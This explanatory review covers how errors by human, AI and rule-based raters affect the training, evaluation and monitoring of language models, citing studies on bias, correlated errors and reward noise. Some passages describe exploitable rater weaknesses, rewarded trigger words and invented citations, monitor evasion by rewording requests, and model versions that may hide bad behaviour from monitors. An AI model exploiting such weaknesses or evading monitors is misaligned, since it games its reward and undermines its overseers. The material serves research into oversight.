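# Using oversight signals for training, evaluation and monitoring: how rater quality limits each use

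## What is an oversight signal, and how is the quality of its rater measured?

An oversight signal is a rating of something an AI system has written or done. People use these ratings to train, evaluate or monitor the system. The rating is often a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether an answer is correct or an action is unsafe. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, need a huge number of ratings because the models learn much of their behaviour from them, and because staff could read only a tiny fraction of what a popular chatbot writes in a day.

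A rater is the person or system that gives the rating. A language model instructed to grade another model's output is an AI rater, though most papers, including *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), use the name "LLM-as-a-judge". A verifier is a rater that checks an output against a known answer or a set of tests. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) sort verifiers by how they check: some match the final answer to a maths problem against a key, some run a program to see whether it passes its tests, and some ask a language model whether the answer agrees with the reference.

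Humans and AI can also share the work of rating. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes two ways to do this. Hybridization combines separate human and AI ratings, for example by sending humans the items on which the AI is unsure. Rater assistance shows a human rater the AI's evidence, critique or verdict.

### One rating, three uses

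Suppose a chatbot's answer contains the sentence "The Danube flows through eight countries." The river flows through ten, so a good rater should reject the sentence. In the 2024 talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers explained that factual accuracy is a convenient test case because people already find it hard to check and it is less a matter of taste than style or helpfulness. Someone still has to decide which verdicts count as a pass. Jain and colleagues let raters choose among verdicts that included "Unsupported" and "Disputed", then counted everything except "Accurate" as inaccurate.

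In training, the rating becomes a reward. Reinforcement learning has a model produce outputs, attaches a number to each, and adjusts the model so that outputs with high numbers become more likely. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

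Suppose the chatbot writes four answers about the Danube, one with the correct "ten" and three with "eight". A rater that makes no mistakes gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, which the formula turns into a push of +1.73 towards the right answer and −0.58 away from each wrong one. If the rater mistakenly accepts one of the wrong answers, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0. That answer then gets the same push as the right one, +1, while the other two get −1, so training pushes the model both towards and away from "eight".

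The reward can come from people, from another model or from a verifier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, and the reward model then scores outputs that no person looks at. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the usual method, which trains the reward model with the Bradley-Terry rule, under which the chance that a person prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). A person makes a mistake by picking the worse response, and the mistake affects the trained model indirectly, through what the reward model learns from it.

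Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with a language model. In the statistical terms of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the AI's probability of preferring A to B replaces the human's. The result depends on how close the two probabilities are and on what training does with the difference. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier and rewards only outputs that pass. It is used mainly in maths and programming, where answer keys and tests are readily available.

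None of these methods perfectly fits facts about rivers. Training on whole answers requires turning verdicts on single sentences into a reward for the whole answer, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares two ways to do this. One gives a continuous score for factual accuracy and adds credit for detail and relevance, since otherwise the model could do well by saying almost nothing. The other gives a binary reward after a check against retrieved documents. The standard method of checking facts, which splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence on each, is also too slow to supply rewards during training, according to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025).

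In evaluation, the same verdict is one data point in a score. If an evaluator samples 1,000 sentences and reports the share the rater accepted, the verdict on the Danube sentence changes that share by a tenth of a percentage point. The verdict changes neither the sentence nor the model that wrote it. People use the score to compare models or decide whether one is ready for release.

Developers sometimes use one rater to give rewards during training and another to score the trained model. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes using a cheap rater without web search for training and a search-based one for the final evaluation. By contrast, *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports using the same AI rater, GPT-4o, with the same grading template, both to give rewards and to score answers on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions.

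In monitoring, the rating affects what happens to the output itself. A monitor that rejects the Danube sentence might hold the answer back or pass it to a human checker. The stakes are usually higher than in this example. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests monitors that watch AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as email. In one of its cases, an agent drafts a phishing message, collects the passwords that come back and emails them to an attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes possible responses to an alert, ranging from replacing the suspicious action with a harmless one, through a detailed audit, to shutting the system down. Responses that take more work or cause more disruption require higher precision, which is the share of alerts that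 are real.

### Counting a rater's mistakes

To measure a rater's quality, researchers usually compare its ratings with reference labels, which are ratings that everyone agrees to trust as a stand-in for the truth (many papers call them "golden labels"). For example, Jain and colleagues collected reference labels from high-quality human raters for 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Items with both a rating and a reference label form a calibration set, and each item falls into one of four cells depending on its rating and its reference label.

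| | Output is truly good | Output is truly bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater accepts** | Correct acceptance | Wrong acceptance |
| **Rater rejects** | Wrong rejection | Correct rejection |

The wrong acceptance rate is the share of truly bad outputs that the rater accepts, and the wrong rejection rate is the share of truly good outputs that it rejects. Each rate uses only one column of the table, so neither depends on how common bad outputs are. Precision does, because it uses a row, which includes both good and bad outputs.

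In these definitions, what counts as "truly good" depends on what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a model that reaches a correct final answer through faulty steps. Accepting that answer is right if the designer cares only about answers, but it is a wrong acceptance if the designer wants sound reasoning.

A single number can sum up the two rates. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, take it from a 1950 paper by Youden:

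J = 1 − wrong acceptance rate − wrong rejection rate

Equivalently, J is the chance that the rater accepts a good output minus the chance that it accepts a bad one. A perfect rater has J = 1. A rater that flips a coin or accepts everything has J = 0, because it is equally likely to accept good and bad outputs. A negative J means the rater is more likely to accept a bad output than a good one. Accuracy can be high even when J = 0. If only 1% of outputs are bad, a rater that accepts everything is right 99% of the time.

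J has a limitation too, because it weights the two error rates equally. A rater that accepts no bad outputs but rejects 20% of good ones has J = 0.8, and so does a rater that rejects no good outputs but accepts 20% of bad ones. Which rater is better depends on what the ratings are used for.

Many raters give a graded score, so someone has to choose a cut-off. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested, for example, rate suspicion from 1 to 10. A lower alarm threshold catches more misuse but also stops more innocent activity, so each monitor has a pair of error rates for every threshold. Plotting these pairs gives the ROC curve. At each threshold, J is the height of the curve above the diagonal line that guessing would produce. Pramod and colleagues measure the share of harmful cases a monitor catches while keeping false alarms below 10% of harmless cases.

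The term "false positive" has opposite meanings in research on training and monitoring. Rad and colleagues, who study training, use it for an incorrect solution that earns a reward, because "positive" there means a pass. Pramod and colleagues, who study monitoring, use it for a flag on a harmless conversation, because "positive" there means an alarm. The meaning of "false negative" reverses in the same way. "Wrong acceptance" and "wrong rejection" mean the same thing in both fields, and J has the same value under either convention.

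Our running example is an imaginary rater that wrongly accepts 10% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, so J = 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. It would accept about 100 of 1,000 false sentences and reject about 100 of 1,000 true ones. Estimating even these two rates precisely takes some effort. If a calibration set contains 100 false sentences and the rater accepts 10, the usual 95% confidence interval for its wrong acceptance rate runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%.

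### Which 10%?

An error rate doesn't show which outputs the rater gets wrong. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends on nothing about the question or output except whether the output is good or bad. It is systematic if its probability also depends on another feature, such as length, format, tone or a particular word. To study systematic errors, the team planted them in a verifier for arithmetic problems. One version rejected correct answers that contained a certain formatting mark. Another accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", whether or not it was correct.

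Some systematic errors are also exploitable, which Gupta and Joshi define as wrong acceptances whose trigger the model can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, a fact-checking rater might accept any sentence with a citation, real or invented. A chatbot that sometimes adds citations can then learn to always add them. A rater that is weak on obscure rivers is much harder to exploit, because the chatbot doesn't choose what its users ask. A verifier that expects "0.5" and rejects "1/2" may teach a model to write decimals, but this error isn't exploitable because it doesn't reward a wrong answer.

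A calibration set can fail to distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Suppose one version of the running rater accepts 10% of false sentences at random, while another accepts every false sentence that has a citation and rejects all the others. If one in ten false sentences in the calibration set has a citation, both versions show a wrong acceptance rate of 10%. If both also have a wrong rejection rate of 10%, both show J = 0.8. Egashira and colleagues point out that random error rates stay constant throughout training, whereas systematic ones can change as the model learns to trigger or avoid the errors. Their experiments therefore track both the reward that the flawed verifier gives and the reward that a perfect one would have given.

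The natural way to compensate for an unreliable rater is to add a second one, which helps most when the two make mistakes on different items. Adding raters helps much less when their errors are correlated, meaning that several raters make mistakes on the same items. For example, ten raters who all trust citations will all accept the same invented source.

### Why the rater is usually a cheap one

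Many tasks have better raters than the imaginary one, but their judgments are hard to get in large numbers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) illustrates this with an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot's reward would reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. That would take too long to do for every training example, so the designer uses a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The robot can pass that check by sweeping the mess under the rug. The paper uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of making the best use of a limited amount of careful judgment.

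The phrase later came to cover a different problem, that of supervising systems that may be better than people at the skills the task requires. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) uses it in this sense, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents this definition alongside the older one. More hours of inspection would not necessarily solve this problem, because the inspector might not understand what they are reading.

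In 2024, the safety team at Google DeepMind began calling this harder problem "amplified oversight" instead of "scalable oversight", explaining that "scalable" wrongly suggested covering large numbers of cases, as in monitoring. Shah and colleagues set a very high standard, that the feedback on a single output should be as good as that of a human who understood all of the AI's reasons for it and had unlimited time to reflect. Shah and Farquhar (2026) state the aim more modestly in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, as enabling weak overseers to give strong AI systems good incentives in training.

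Even if amplified oversight works, judgment will still be in short supply. Shah and colleagues expect it to be too expensive to apply to every action in training, let alone in deployment, so they propose that cheaper, less accurate AI judges handle most actions. They call the rater a "judge" in both training and deployment, and argue that it needs many of the same properties in both.

Training, evaluation and monitoring should each strain the rater differently. Training in effect searches for the rater's errors, even if nobody intends it to, because the algorithm repeatedly tries outputs and reinforces those that score well. This is why people worry about Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Evaluation averages the rater's judgments over a sample, so wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel. A monitor mostly checks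 harmless behaviour, because the base rate (the share of all cases that are truly bad) is low. Its value depends on how it handles the few bad cases, which may be unlike any in its calibration set.

That prediction is somewhat too simple. An attacker who rewords a request until the monitor no longer flags it is also searching for weak points. To a lesser extent, so is a developer who tries twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best evaluation score. Shah and colleagues see a similar risk in choosing model versions by how rarely a monitor flags them, which could favour a version that hides its bad behaviour better, though they expect the effect to be minor in practice.

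## What do human and AI raters get wrong?

The rater in the running example is equally likely to be wrong about any output, but real raters are more accurate on some outputs than on others, often for reasons that have little to do with whether the output is good.

### Human raters

People often disagree about the right rating even when they are paying attention. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used questions that had each been answered by 100 people. In the main set, people read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. At least 80% of them chose the same answer on only 179 of 1,000 items. The questions come from a collection that researchers use to study disagreement, so ordinary tasks may well produce more agreement. If an item splits people 70 to 30, a rater picked at random has a 30% chance of contradicting the majority,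 even without being careless.

Other ratings are simply wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human verdicts on individual steps of maths solutions, are incorrect. That figure doesn't separate errors caused by inattention from those caused by lack of knowledge. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention among the causes of human error. According to the agenda, attention is likely to be a particular problem for people who audit AI systems, because nearly everything they see is harmless and they have to stay alert for a rare failure. The agenda proposes measuring this but gives no error rates.

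Lack of expertise matters more as AI systems take on harder work. A person reading a program, for example, may not be able to tell whether it will run. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked annotators to check whether revised answers to difficult questions about software, maths and logic had fixed a known error. The annotators marked 16 of 110 samples as outside their knowledge. Without that option, they would have had to guess on about one item in seven.

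Raters who can't check the substance of an answer, or don't have time to, may judge it by how it reads. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate chatbots' answers over three rounds of increasingly dense tasks. In the later rounds, the evaluators relied more on fluency and structure, and accepted well-written wrong answers. The team also changed the scoring forms between rounds, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the denser tasks. Tone and confidence can help non-experts judge whether a human expert is trustworthy, as AISI notes, but a language model can write confidently whether or not it is right.

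Two other preferences have been known for longer. Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's views (cited in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026). In a 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues found that people also tend to rate longer summaries more highly.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider whether a rater's judgement also shifts with their emotional state. They suggest that people under sustained strain, for instance from reading about abuse or self-harm all day, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. In their model, the overall preference for the comforting answer rises by f × δ, where f is the fraction of ratings that come from people in this state and δ is how much the state raises their chance of preferring that answer. With f = 20%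 and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47 in favour of the comforting answer. Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, because it is always in the same direction.

This part of the framework is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrative. Strain is documented among content moderators and people who label harmful material, many of whom see violent content repeatedly, work at high volume and get little support. There is little direct evidence on whether people who compare chatbot answers work under similar strain, and the paper does not measure how strain affects their ratings. It does make testable predictions. A rater's preference for validation should grow with exposure to distressing content, though only companies with individual rating records can check this. Trained models should show the effect in answers about grief or loneliness,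 but hardly at all in answers to neutral questions.

### AI raters

Like human raters, AI raters tend to prefer longer text. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four AI raters compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs that produced a winner, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Some of those extra words may have improved the summaries by adding facts. The team then had the models rewrite every summary to about 10% of its article's length, which cut the average gap to about one word, but the longer summary still won 57% of the time.

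AI raters can be more or less biased toward longer responses than humans are, depending on the model. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI raters, compares their preference for longer responses with that of human raters. GPT-4o-mini scored 11.3 points above the humans and Llama 3.3 70B scored 9.9 above, while two smaller models scored about 2 points below.

Once Zarei and colleagues had equalised the lengths, the order of the summaries became the main problem. They showed each pair to the raters in both orders and required a winner. A rater that chose the same position both times had contradicted itself, which happened on 24% of pairs for the most consistent rater and 53% for the least consistent. At least one of the two contradictory verdicts must be wrong, so this test needs no reference labels. The raters usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt,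 so moving the article could reverse the bias. The researchers think that raters use position to break ties when they have to choose between summaries of similar quality. Consistent with this, letting raters answer "equal" and making them assess each criterion separately cut order-related disagreements by 44% to 65%.

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model that ranks its own answers highly may have written good ones. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, got around this by comparing different raters' rankings of the same answer. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from doctors, then each ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed it. All eight models ranked their own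 answers higher than the others did, including models whose answers ranked among the weakest. Telling the models who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, so the bias doesn't depend on having that information. A possible explanation, from earlier work that the paper cites, is that AI raters give higher scores to text they find predictable, which includes their own writing.

The comparison is with other AI raters, not doctors, so it can't show which ranking was more accurate. Zarei and colleagues found no self-preference overall, though only one of their four raters had also written summaries.

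A more serious weakness is that many AI raters accept wrong answers that look right. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) reported that two models of the time, from DeepSeek and Google, labelled incorrect solutions to olympiad maths problems "correct" about as often as correct ones, so J was close to zero. Raters have improved since, but a plausible explanation can still sway many of them. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), Cai, Wang and colleagues asked 14 AI raters whether the same answers to questions about images were correct, first without an explanation and then with one that supported the answer.

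| Average of 14 AI raters | Wrong acceptance rate | Wrong rejection rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.6% | 23.3% | 0.19 |
| Answer with a plain explanation | 70.3% | 12.6% | 0.17 |

These raters were weak, answering only about half of the questions correctly themselves on average. The explanation barely changed their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it made them more likely to accept any answer, much like moving the cut-off along the same ROC curve. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the change. Arguments that used persuasion techniques worked no better than plain explanations. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although on a second set of questions explanations did make Luna more likely to accept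 wrong answers.

AI raters also tend to miss errors that they couldn't have fixed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, and had a small model revise each answer twice, once with a hint about the error and once without. Where only the revision with the hint fixed the error, they asked a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, which revision was better. It chose the correct one 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the error itself without a hint, and 72.2% of the time on questions where it needed one. In real conversations, a stronger rater preferred the successful revision only 34% to 54% of the time, but that result is much less certain because the labels for which revisions succeeded agreed poorly with human checks.

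*SLMJury* (2026) found a similar lean towards acceptance in small AI raters, where 60% to 65% of the top three models' errors were wrong acceptances. That share also depends on how many wrong answers the test contained. Having the official answer can reverse the lean. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI rater with the official answers to legal questions accepted about 3% of bad answers but rejected 15% of good ones, often because they were correct but not specific enough. Its J of 0.82 is close to the running rater's 0.8, but its mix of errors is very different.

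Finally, an AI rater can give different verdicts on the same item. Developers usually try to prevent this by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four AI raters ten times each at this setting, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the rater. For the main rater, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 5% of verdicts flipped overall, but about 40% flipped on the items where its verdict ever changed. Ayyagari suspects the cause is tiny rounding differences that depend on how cloud servers group requests, but did not test this. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a higher average flip rate of 13.6%. Older studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that raters gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, and as little as 70% of the time at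 temperature one.

Averaging repeated ratings reduces this instability but leaves any consistent bias in place. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), AI raters scored school essays very consistently, but each had its own tendency to be too harsh or too lenient. The paper concludes that repeating the ratings makes a biased estimate more precise.

### Verifiers

Verifiers that use fixed rules to compare a final answer with an answer key mostly make the opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used verifiers of this kind on problems from four maths datasets. At least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but the average share of correct answers they rejected ranged from 7% to 14%. On a broader set of questions that included physics and finance, they rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers.

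Checkers usually reject correct answers because the same answer can be written in many ways. One checker rejected 45° because the key had π/4. Recall was also lower for stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to their solving harder problems, whose answers are more difficult to match. Acceptance rates also depend on the checker's settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

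An AI verifier can recognise that 45° and π/4 are equal, but it may also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report error rates for an AI verifier and a rule checker on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems. The AI verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which gives J = 0.50 (J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates). The rule checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, which gives J = 0.90.

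Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. Rule-based verifiers can accept too much, as when programs that run tests accept faulty code because the tests are incomplete. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, the measured success rates of code-writing models fell by as much as 28.9%. Models used as verifiers can also reject too much. One reward model for maths rejected 39.2% of correct answers, though it accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

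### When raters make the same mistakes

Suppose three copies of the rater in the running example vote on each output, and an output passes if at least two accept it. If their errors are independent, the wrong acceptance rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, but if all three always make mistakes on the same outputs, it stays at 10%.

Kohli measured where real AI raters fall between these extremes, using nine leading models from seven families. The calculation starts with φ, the average correlation between two raters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. For k raters,

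effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With nine raters and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18, meaning that the nine raters provided about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more raters of the same kind could never raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of a panel of nine AI models was right on 72.0% of items, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models had made the same number of errors independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent correlated errors, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

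People disagreed on these questions too, and Kohli used the majority human answer as the reference label, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable minority views. But the nine models carried only 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench, a test in which each item has a fixed correct choice. They were right on 92.7% of those items, so the correlation reduced their accuracy less. On the contentious questions, Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would carry between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, so human errors are also correlated, but less than the models' errors.

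Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same formula to human raters who share working conditions. A pool of 1,000 raters working in groups of 200 provides about as much information as 48 independent raters if ratings within a group have a correlation of just 0.1. Nobody has measured the real correlation among people who rate chatbot answers.

### Faulty instructions and rubrics

Sometimes a rater follows its instructions exactly and still gives a wrong rating. Suppose raters checking facts about the Danube are told to accept any sentence that a web page supports. If some page wrongly lists eight countries along the river, even a perfectly careful rater will accept a sentence that repeats the error. Replacing the rater won't help, because the mistake is in the instructions. A rubric, which is a list of criteria for scoring an answer, can have the same problem.

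*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) shows how much a rater's accuracy can depend on the question it is asked. The researchers gave three AI raters explanations of why a request had been denied, and tested whether the raters could tell which explanations were useful, meaning that following them would get the request approved. When the researchers asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the raters gave 84% to 89% of explanations a high score, and their scores barely distinguished useful explanations from useless ones, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.62. (AUROC is the chance that a rater scores a random good item above a random bad one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers asked directly whether changing the facts an explanation named would get the request approved, one of the same raters reached 0.97.

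Using a better rater can remove rating errors without fixing errors in the rubric. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained models using medical rubrics. With a weak AI rater, a growing share of the newly credited criteria had not been met. This trend didn't appear with a strong rater, and the trained model got better at satisfying the rubric. But other AI raters, judging without the rubric, still preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts.

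In practice, the two kinds of error can be hard to separate. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well AI raters grade university-level proofs, includes problems that ask for a proof of a false statement. Human graders noticed that one such statement was false and gave the supposed proofs 0 out of 1, while nearly all the leading AI raters gave them 0.9. The problem was faulty, but a rater that checked the statement could have caught the error. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to have the most reliable rater available apply the instructions to a few items. If its ratings still conflict with what the designer wants, the instructions need changing.

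### Which failures are random, and which are systematic?

Few of these failures are purely random in the sense defined earlier. Even unstable verdicts occur mostly on close calls, although the direction of each flip looks random. Position bias consistently helps or hurts a model if the evaluator always puts that model's answer first, but it becomes closer to random error if the evaluator shuffles the order.

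| Failure | Class | What the error depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Individual disagreement and lapses of attention | Mostly random | Who rates the item, and when |
| Lack of expertise or time | Systematic | How hard the output is to check |
| Preference for agreeable, confident or long answers | Systematic | Content, tone and length |
| Rater state | Systematic, if it occurs | Emotional content and working conditions |
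| Position bias | Systematic, or closer to random if the order is shuffled | Where the output appears |
| Self-preference | Systematic | Which model wrote the output |
| Acceptance of plausible wrong answers | Systematic | The explanation, and whether the rater could solve the problem |
| Unstable verdicts | Mostly random | How close the call is |
| Rule checkers' wrong rejections | Systematic | How the answer is written |
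| Incomplete tests | Systematic | Whether the fault lies in something the tests cover |
| Faulty instructions or rubrics | Systematic | What the instructions leave out or get wrong |

Correlation can affect any of these failures, so it doesn't have its own row. For example, disagreement among individuals is mostly random, but it becomes systematic when a whole group of raters shares the same view. The systematic failures differ in how easily a model could exploit them. A model can learn to write longer answers or add a convincing explanation, but it usually can't choose where its answer appears in a comparison.

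## How much rater error can training absorb?

Training can tolerate a good deal of random rater error. A mistaken reward pushes the model the wrong way, but training combines a very large number of rewards, so random mistakes partly cancel out. The combined push is weaker but still in the right direction, and Youden's J measures its strength.

### Why random errors scale the signal by J

Call the rater's wrong acceptance rate a and its wrong rejection rate b, and suppose that a share s of the model's responses to a question are good. Each response earns 1 if the rater accepts it and 0 if not. On average, a good response earns 1 − b and a bad one earns a, so the average for the whole group is

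s × (1 − b) + (1 − s) × a = a + J × s

because J = 1 − a − b. GRPO compares each response's reward with this average:

good response: (1 − b) − (a + J × s) = J × (1 − s)

bad response: a − (a + J × s) = −J × s

A perfect rater would give right answers 1 − s and wrong answers −s, so random errors multiply both numbers by J. In the Danube example, one answer in four was right, so a perfect rater gives the right answer +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before any division by the standard deviation. The rater in the running example, with J = 0.8, gives them +0.6 and −0.2 on average. A single group can still mislead the model, but averaged over many groups, the signal is 80% as large as a perfect rater's.

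GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the factor somewhat. Rad and colleagues show that the gap between the average push on good responses and on bad ones becomes J/σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q is the share of responses that the rater accepts. If the model is right half the time, the rater in the running example produces 80% of the gap that an error-free rater would. If the model is right 90% of the time, that falls to 62% because the rater's mistakes make the rewards vary more, so the model's last few errors are the slowest to train away.

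At J = 0, good and bad responses receive the same average reward, so updates change the model without improving it. When J is negative, training teaches the model to make mistakes, and more training makes it worse.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used tests to decide whether each program was correct, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs, it solved these shares:

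| J | Wrong acceptance rate | Wrong rejection rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The two rows with J = 0.3 show that wrong acceptances harm training more than wrong rejections. Rad and colleagues present this as support for their theory, but the long-run rates they derive imply the opposite. The share of bad responses eventually shrinks like 1/t², where t is training time, if there are no wrong rejections, but only like 1/t if there are some. The experiment did not get near that stage, since even the best model solved only a fifth of the problems. At the model's starting accuracy, J/σ is about 1.6 for the rater whose only errors are wrong rejections and 0.7 for the one whose only errors are wrong acceptances, which fits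 the result. However, that calculation assumes large groups, and the experiment used groups of eight.

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found the same asymmetry in arithmetic. For a fixed total reward error, the model ended up more accurate when more of the error came from rewards that were too low. Rejecting a right answer weakens the training towards it, whereas accepting a wrong answer trains the model to produce it.

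### How many rewards can be wrong?

The best-known demonstration of robustness is *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025). Lv, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and reversed every reward on a random share of the questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and right answers 0. With 40% of questions reversed, J is only 0.2, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed. At 50%, where J = 0, training failed.

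A second experiment in the same paper makes the small gap look less impressive. Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First, I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21% but later fell as the model kept re-examining its reasoning until it ran out of space. Most of the improvement from 5% evidently didn't depend on knowing which answers were right. Accurate rewards added 5.6 points to that peak, and flipping 40% of the rewards removed 3.8 of those points.

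Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did far worse. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, even though J was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning ability, since it also lagged well behind Qwen when no rewards were reversed.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, give a more specific explanation. They corrupted the answer key instead of the rewards, replacing correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept most of their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of the key corrupted, while Llama models deteriorated at 50%. On maths, Llama's training reward rose almost identically however much of the key was wrong, which suggests it was memorising answers. An AI rater also found that Llama's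 reasoning often failed to support its correct answers. After extra training on maths texts and worked solutions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could learn even from a key that was 70% wrong.

The harm from rater errors also depends on how they are spread. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which flipping the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered the best validation reward by 3.0 to 4.7 points compared with a clean run. Flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups kept it within 2 points. Lv and colleagues, by contrast, had expected flips on individual responses to do little harm, so they flipped all the responses to a question together.

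GRPO's arithmetic may explain this. Suppose all eight responses to a hard question are wrong. If the rater accepts all of them, every response earns 1, and the model learns nothing because the rewards are still equal. If the rater accepts just one, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, and training makes it more likely. Real checkers seem to fall between these cases. Another audit that Gupta and Joshi cite found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on eight responses to the same question, though the responses' shared difficulty may account for part of it.

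### When a delay becomes a lasting loss

In the simplest theory, a rater with J above zero only slows the model's learning. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect rater. Training with the rater in the running example would take about 1.25 times as many, and more late in training. But because computing time is expensive, developers usually fix the number of steps in advance, so a model that learns more slowly is less accurate when training stops, as in the table above.

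Extra training steps may not help if developers also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. Many do this to keep training stable, measuring the drift with KL divergence. The model settles where the penalty balances the reward. An inaccurate rater weakens the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, so the model settles closer to where it started.

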